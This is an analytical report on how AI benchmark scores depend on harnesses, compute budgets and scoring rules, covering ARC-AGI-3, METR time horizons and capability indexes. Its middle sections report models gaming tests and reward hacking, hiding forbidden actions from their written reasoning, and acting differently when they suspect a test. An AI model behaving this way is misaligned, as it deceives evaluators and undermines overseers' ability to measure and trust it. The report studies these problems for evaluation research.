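ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal. It has to work them out by choosing actions and seeing what changes in the text version of the screen it receives after each one. The early levels of a game serve as a tutorial for the harder ones.

Official scores come from a "Semi-Private" set of unpublished games. Companies agree not to keep the data, but the games pass through their servers during a test, so ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time.

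The score measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A Hacker News comment signed "Francois", apparently by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, explains that the scoring discounts brute force and rewards harder levels more than tutorial ones. It was inspired by a standard measure from robot navigation, success weighted by path length:

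$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\,l_i)}$$

Here N is the number of trials, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, lᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches its goal by a path twice as long as the shortest one earns half credit. ARC-AGI-3 compares a model's actions with the human baseline instead of a shortest path.

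A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra completed 62.7% of the games. Similarly, ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### What each harness lets the model remember

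Before a frontier model acts, it usually writes out private reasoning. OpenAI examined ARC Prize's official harness in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found that the harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

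OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

By September ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings on each:

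| Effort setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

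With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects Astra's score. Astra scores 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, which is 34 points above its best Standard result. The most expensive Provider Adapter run also cost less than the cheapest Standard run. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved on both harnesses.

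On the Standard harness, scores differ by up to 45 points between settings, and the order is odd, since "low" scores half as much as "none". ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

### What this does to a comparison with rivals

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5, the highest on the benchmark when Anthropic released the model in July. Astra's 99.9% is about 70 points higher, but the Opus 5 score presumably comes from the Standard harness, because ARC Prize published it before reporting results from two harnesses. Astra's best Standard score is 32.5 points higher than Opus 5's. That comparison is still uneven, because ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort. At high effort on the Standard harness, Astra leads by 24.6 points.

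Astra is well ahead in all three comparisons, but a different choice of harness could reverse the order. NVIDIA claims that its AVO agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and AVO does much more than manage memory, but comparing that 100% with Astra's 62.7% would make Opus 5 look far better.

News coverage made a similar mistake with OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

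But TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. We can't subtract one score from the other because the two tests used different games and slightly different software, but the harness alone is very unlikely to explain Astra's 99.9%.

By 22 November, several newer models had scores close to Astra's. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, with no score for Claude Opus 5.5. These are probably Provider Adapter results, but the table doesn't name the harness. It gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so it doesn't show whether ARC Prize has run these models on both harnesses, as it said in September it would.

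The same column mixes Standard and Provider Adapter scores without labeling them. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 is far above anything Astra achieved on the Standard harness, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is a Standard score. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% is therefore hard to interpret, because it beats Astra by almost ten points if it is a Standard score but trails by 27 if it is a Provider Adapter score.

### Identical conditions or intended conditions

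OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the settings that customers use. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain that reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered in July that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

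The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games this way. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. This is closer to what a customer buys, but it makes it harder to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better software around it.

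OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since its post also urges programmers to adopt its newer interface, but its argument is strong. Removing a feature from two models affects them unequally if only one relies on it. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that the Claude interface already had. If it had, the standard setup unintentionally handicapped OpenAI's model. ARC Prize also aims to give people and AI systems the same test, and the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next.

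But if every developer may choose its own setup, it isn't obvious how much help a model should get. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. For a comparison with people, it seems reasonable to allow the model memory but no further help. An official assessing danger has no reason to limit the help and should look at results from the strongest harness available.

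Whether the benchmark is saturated also depends on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score as proof that the model has reached the ceiling. This is right for the Provider Adapter, where another 0.1 points would be meaningless, but on the Standard harness Astra was still 37 points short. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and reports that with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove a model was AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

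### How much computing the model may use

A computing budget that is too small can hide a model's ability, as a poor harness can. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI had found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber tests typically allowed. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, extended this work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI raised each model's budget in steps and recorded how the score changed.

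On AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on public software benchmarks by about 25%, though AISI doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

The main reason is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI fitted a power law:

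$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{b}, \quad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a failure on one of them may only mean that the tester stopped too early. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions. The fitted law implies a much smaller increase, with a 40-hour task needing at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so the rule of thumb is best treated as very rough.

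The most important finding for comparing similar models is that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI estimated each model's time horizon on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to 14 for the best models. Two models that look close on a small budget can therefore be far apart on a large one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the post, also notes that differences between frontier models often become clearer with more compute.

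The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is progressing. For models released over the past year, the trend in these time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens are most useful when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A timeout or a cap on the number of steps can also stop a score from rising before the model reaches its limit.

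### Reading scores against costs

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each result by score and cost, and connects one model's results at different effort settings with a line. Readers can use these lines to compare two models' scores at the same cost, or their costs at the same score. Either comparison is usually more informative than comparing the models' highest scores.

Two models' curves can cross, so which model is better can depend on the budget. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks at $1 per task and 55% at $10, while model B solves 40% at $1 and 65% at $10. This could happen if A finishes short tasks efficiently but loses track on long ones, while B plans and checks so much that it exhausts a small budget. A company with millions of routine requests should prefer A, while a government worried about a well-funded attacker should worry more about B. AISI points out that token prices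 are falling, so what only a rich attacker can afford today may be cheap later.

Effort settings don't reliably indicate cost. On the Standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning effort as at max, presumably because it wasted so many moves. Two models both set to "high" may also use very different amounts of computing. Token counts are an imperfect guide to cost too, since companies divide text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them.

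The cost figures depend on what the tester counts. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which include the seller's profit. It estimates that a human player costs $12.78 per game attempted if it counts the fee for showing up, but less than a tenth of a cent if it counts only the energy the player's brain used, priced as electricity.

Spending limits can also differ between models in the same table. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, yet all 12 Astra results cost more than that. ARC Prize may have made an exception or defined a run differently. If it held other models to the cap, Astra had an advantage that can't be seen from the scores.

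### What a fair comparison must report

For each model, a reader needs to know:

- the exact version and effort setting, and whether a fallback model answered any of the tasks
- what the harness keeps from one step to the next, how it shortens a long history, and which tools it provides
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and how the tester scored runs that reached them
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average or counts only the best attempt
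- which tasks the tester used, and whether they were public
- the tokens and money the model actually used, and the prices behind the cost figure
- whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

Published results often omit the last item because it requires tests at more than one budget. AISI is trying to make this testing cheaper by finding the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, and by using cheaper runs to predict the results of expensive ones. Until those methods are ready, a score from a single budget is best read as the least the model can do under those conditions.

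## GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: how scoring rules change a result

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. All three estimates come from the same set of runs. METR (2026) published them together and considers none of them a robust measurement.

### How METR computes a time horizon

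If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When the model succeeds, it usually takes much less than two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For tasks without reliable timings, METR relies mostly on experts' estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

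Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

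The same curve gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Solving for t gives:

$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, or two hours. Model B has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, so its 80% horizon is about three hours. A buyer who needs reliable work might therefore prefer B, even though its 50% horizon is shorter.

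The curve also doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Three ways to score a cheating run

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, but it also tried two alternatives:

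| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. None of these intervals accounts for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24.

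Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose a model could honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks but cheats successfully on 30 of them. A fair measure of its honest ability is 60%, and which rule gives that answer depends on where the model cheats:

| Where the model cheats | Score if cheating is failure | Score if those tasks are left out | Score if cheating is success |
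|---|---|---|---|
| Only on tasks it couldn't solve | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| On tasks at random | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| Only on tasks it could solve | 30% | 43% | 60% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating doesn't look random. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Models are least likely to solve long tasks honestly, so the top row is probably the closest match and 11.3 hours the most sensible of the three figures. That figure would still be too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating.

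METR could reach a conclusion about risk without a precise horizon. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. However, OpenAI supplied those scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

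### Too few long tasks

Long horizons would be uncertain even if no model cheated. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Solving one more task can roughly triple a model's time horizon, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the five long tasks each take 16 hours, β is 0.6, and only these tasks determine the curve's position. A model that solves three of them has a 50% horizon of about 26 hours, while one that solves four has a horizon of about 79 hours. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, which reduces this effect, but the shorter tasks provide little information about the horizon of a model that solves nearly all of them.

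Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take its 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, since the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the model's limits. METR's David Rein has also publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is.

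### Ranking Sol against Mythos Preview

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes Sol's 11.3 hours as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Mythos. This is a fair reading of the point estimates, and the comparison is consistent because all three use METR's standard rule. But the intervals don't support a ranking of Sol and Mythos Preview.

We can check this roughly by taking 16 hours as Mythos Preview's estimate and comparing the models by ratio, because METR's scale is logarithmic. Mythos Preview's horizon is then 1.4 times Sol's. If we combine the two models' intervals as though they were independent, the true ratio could be from about a third to nearly six. A paired comparison on the same tasks would probably narrow this range, but we would still need a rule for scoring the runs in which Sol cheated.

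If METR leaves out the cheating runs, the order reverses and Sol's horizon is more than four times as long as Mythos Preview's. That lead isn't statistically significant either. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimated horizon is at least 17 times as long, but both figures are outside the range METR considers reliable. We therefore can't use the time horizon to determine which model is more capable.

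The method is much better at showing progress over years than at distinguishing competing models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that pace, the interval for Mythos Preview covers almost 11 months of progress, while competing companies now release models within weeks of each other.

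A missing time-horizon estimate is not evidence that a model is weaker. METR's page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR has limited capacity and says its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models.

### Some models cheat more than others

Models don't all cheat equally often and on the same tasks, so a scoring rule can distort their results differently. According to Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if its exploits counted. Counting exploits thus roughly doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4, but increased the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol 24-fold.

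The tendency probably comes from training. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that models trained by trial and error to earn a reward may learn unintended ways to get it, which is called reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers exploited flaws in scoring code even though they disavowed such strategies when asked.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) says the sample was five models with 475 runs each, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026)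 reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that 6.3-point gap would be roughly 2 to 10 points, so the two models probably differ. Repeated runs on the same task would make the true interval wider. The rates are minimums, because AISI flagged cheating with another language model, which may have missed some cases. If it missed more cases for one model than for the other, part of the gap could come from differences in detection.

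AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and it thinks the details of a model's training matter more. It counted most attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published scores, and to its knowledge, those scores include no successful cheating. The review slows evaluations and is hard to replace with simpler checks. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often took the forbidden action without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

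Newer models differ even more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays results that the security company Gray Swan obtained on 25 scenarios:

| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is weak evidence of a difference, but the gap between either figure and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. These scenarios test for reward hacking, so Gemini 3.8 Flash wouldn't necessarily cheat in 62.8% of ordinary tasks.

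Gray Swan (2026) announced its public tracker on 1 December. The announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates, and it lists GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two sets of results may come from different dates. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. It says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. NVIDIA's open models were among the worst for reward hacking, which is mild evidence that the tracker is independent.

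Differences this large can decide a close comparison. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra loses almost nothing when cheating counts as failure, so that rule favours it, while a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash benefits if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure is usually better for a buyer, who presumably wants the work done as requested. For an official assessing danger, that rule may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it without cheating.

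An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed cheating rate per model, because METR believes the rate also depends on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task. It's better to publish the cheating rate on the test itself along with the score under each rule. If one model leads under every rule, readers don't have to choose a rule to tell which model did better.

### When a model recognises the test

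A model with a low cheating rate may be well behaved, or it may have recognised that its behavior was being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions that they were being tested more often than earlier Claude models did (see the first section).

METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

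Comparisons of cheating rates are less reliable if one model recognises tests more often than another. Suppose two models each cheat in 20% of runs when they don't suspect a test and in 2% when they do. If one suspects a test in 10% of runs and the other in 80%, their measured cheating rates will be about 18% and 6%. The second model will seem to cheat about a third as often, although the two would cheat equally often in real use if neither suspected a test.

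Nobody knows how much of the gap in Gray Swan's results this explains. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that only deep access to a company's internal systems could settle the question, which a test before release doesn't provide.

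### What the hours mean outside the test

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, which makes results easier to compare but makes the tasks less like most jobs. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. It also found that project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

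The human times are also debatable. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. METR itself says that its times are probably too long because its participants, like new hires or freelancers, don't know the project as a regular employee would. These objections are important for judging what a 10-hour horizon means for employment, but less so for ranking two models, because both face the same tasks and the same human times.

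Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about nine minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three to four times too long. But Naam's comparison uses horizons projected from a composite index, so some of the error may come from the projection.

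METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's report on *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

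Astra's work week and Sol's 11.3 hours aren't directly comparable because they came from different tests. When METR (2026) released the previous version of its suite in January, it acknowledged that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes the quantity it estimates. The November changes seem larger. Longer tasks should help METR find the upper limit of a strong model's ability, but METR still needs a rule about cheating.

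The update also includes work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two models with the same time horizon on software tasks could differ considerably on work like this, and the comparison would also depend on who grades it.

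## The gap between American and Chinese models: how indexes rank and date models

Officials often ask how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, range from about two months to more than eight. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it.

CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months and also calculated the lag implied by DeepSeek's own benchmark results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured the lag on cyber tasks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb dated open models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The last row of the table is calculated from Epoch AI's index scores as of 1 September. Each lag is the time between the releases of V4 Pro and the American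 model in the same row.

| Source | Tests | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | more than 7 months |
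| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5, which scored slightly higher | about 8.5 months |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests and from how each index combines the results.

### Weighted averages and revised indexes

Artificial Analysis uses the simplest method, a weighted average:

$$\text{Index} = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

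Here sₖ is the model's score on test k and wₖ is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in version 5.0 of the index, in four categories that each count for a quarter: knowledge work, coding, science and general questions.

The weights are judgements about what matters, and a buyer may reasonably disagree with them. For example, not making up answers counts for 5% of the index. The tests are also mostly in English, so the index may be a poor guide for someone who works in Chinese.

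Some of the tests are small. CritPt, a science test, has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so each problem is worth a quarter of a point on the index. If a model solves about half the tasks on every test, and we treat each task as pass or fail, random variation in the choice of tasks alone gives its index score a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points.

The tests that Artificial Analysis marks as private now carry 60% of the weight. A change like this can widen a gap considerably even if the models stay the same. For example, CAISI compared V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, two of which were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. Opus 4.6 averaged 61.5% on those two and V4 Pro averaged 45%. On the other seven, Opus 4.6 averaged 81.3% and V4 Pro 79.9%. An index that gave the held-out tests 10% of the weight would put Opus 4.6 about three points ahead. At 60%, its lead would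 be more than ten points.

One explanation is that public tasks had leaked into V4 Pro's training data. But the held-out tests also involve different work, with one covering abstract reasoning and the other porting software between programming languages. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a cyber test that was not held out, so leaks probably aren't the only cause.

Revisions to the index make it hard to follow a gap over time. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind GPT-5.5. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within three points of Claude Fable 5.

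Part of the apparent halving of the gap over 11 weeks may come from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, which upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. Part of any difference between this summer's gap and the current one may likewise come from the move to version 5.0.

The company's reasons for these changes are sensible. Version 4.1 moved towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and added harder, more realistic tasks to separate the leading models better. Artificial Analysis then brought forward some changes planned for version 5, including a test of business workflows with private tasks.

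### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A weighted average requires every model to take every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, and most models have results on only some of them. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

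Cₘ is the ability of model m, which becomes its score on the index. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose ability equals that difficulty should score 50% on the benchmark. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the expected score rises as ability increases.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, models at 140 and 150 on the index should score 39% and 59%, a gap of 20 percentage points. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%, a gap of 47 percentage points. A benchmark is little help in telling which model is better when the models are all far above or all far below its difficulty level, because they all score near 100% or near 0%.

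Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Each ability estimate comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the model's ability with 90% probability if the statistical assumptions hold.

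New data can change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the table cited in the first section, but in Epoch AI's September data GPT-5.2 leads 153.31 to 153.06.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by keeping the estimated difficulties and slopes but recalculating each model's ability from benchmarks in one field.

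CAISI uses a simpler version of the same method. It estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark, and gives every task the same slope. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% interval of just under 30 points on either side. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

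CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight, which widens the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. The cyber and abstract reasoning fields contain one test each, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, share one fifth of the weight. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine scores, but by 7.7 when they are averaged by field.

DeepSeek might object to this weighting, though it isn't obvious that three mathematics contests deserve a third of the total. DeepSeek has an interest in a small gap, and CAISI, as a US government body, may have an interest in a large one. But CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them by their results, and Epoch AI's scores imply about the same lag. Eight months is therefore a more credible estimate of V4 Pro's general lag than two.

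### Ratings from votes

Rankings based on human votes between pairs of anonymous answers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a rating R so that the chance of model A winning a vote against model B is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the same kind of curve as in item response theory, but with a rival model in place of a task. A 40-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

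In 2025, critics objected that Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of this kind, let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. The site's operators defended their policy. Selecting the best result can inflate a model's rating. For example, if a company submits ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. That error is small, but it can change the order of closely rated models.

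Percentage gaps between ratings are also misleading. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, for a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. Suppose such a figure came from ratings of 1,500 and 1,460. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predicted votes, but it would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. The predicted share of votes is much easier to interpret than the percentage gap.

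### Open against closed, Chinese against American

The gap between open and closed models is currently similar to the gap between Chinese and American models because the strongest open models are Chinese. People often treat the two gaps as the same, but the similarity is fairly recent. In July 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was only one point behind the leader on Epoch AI's index and well ahead of the Chinese models. Also, some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

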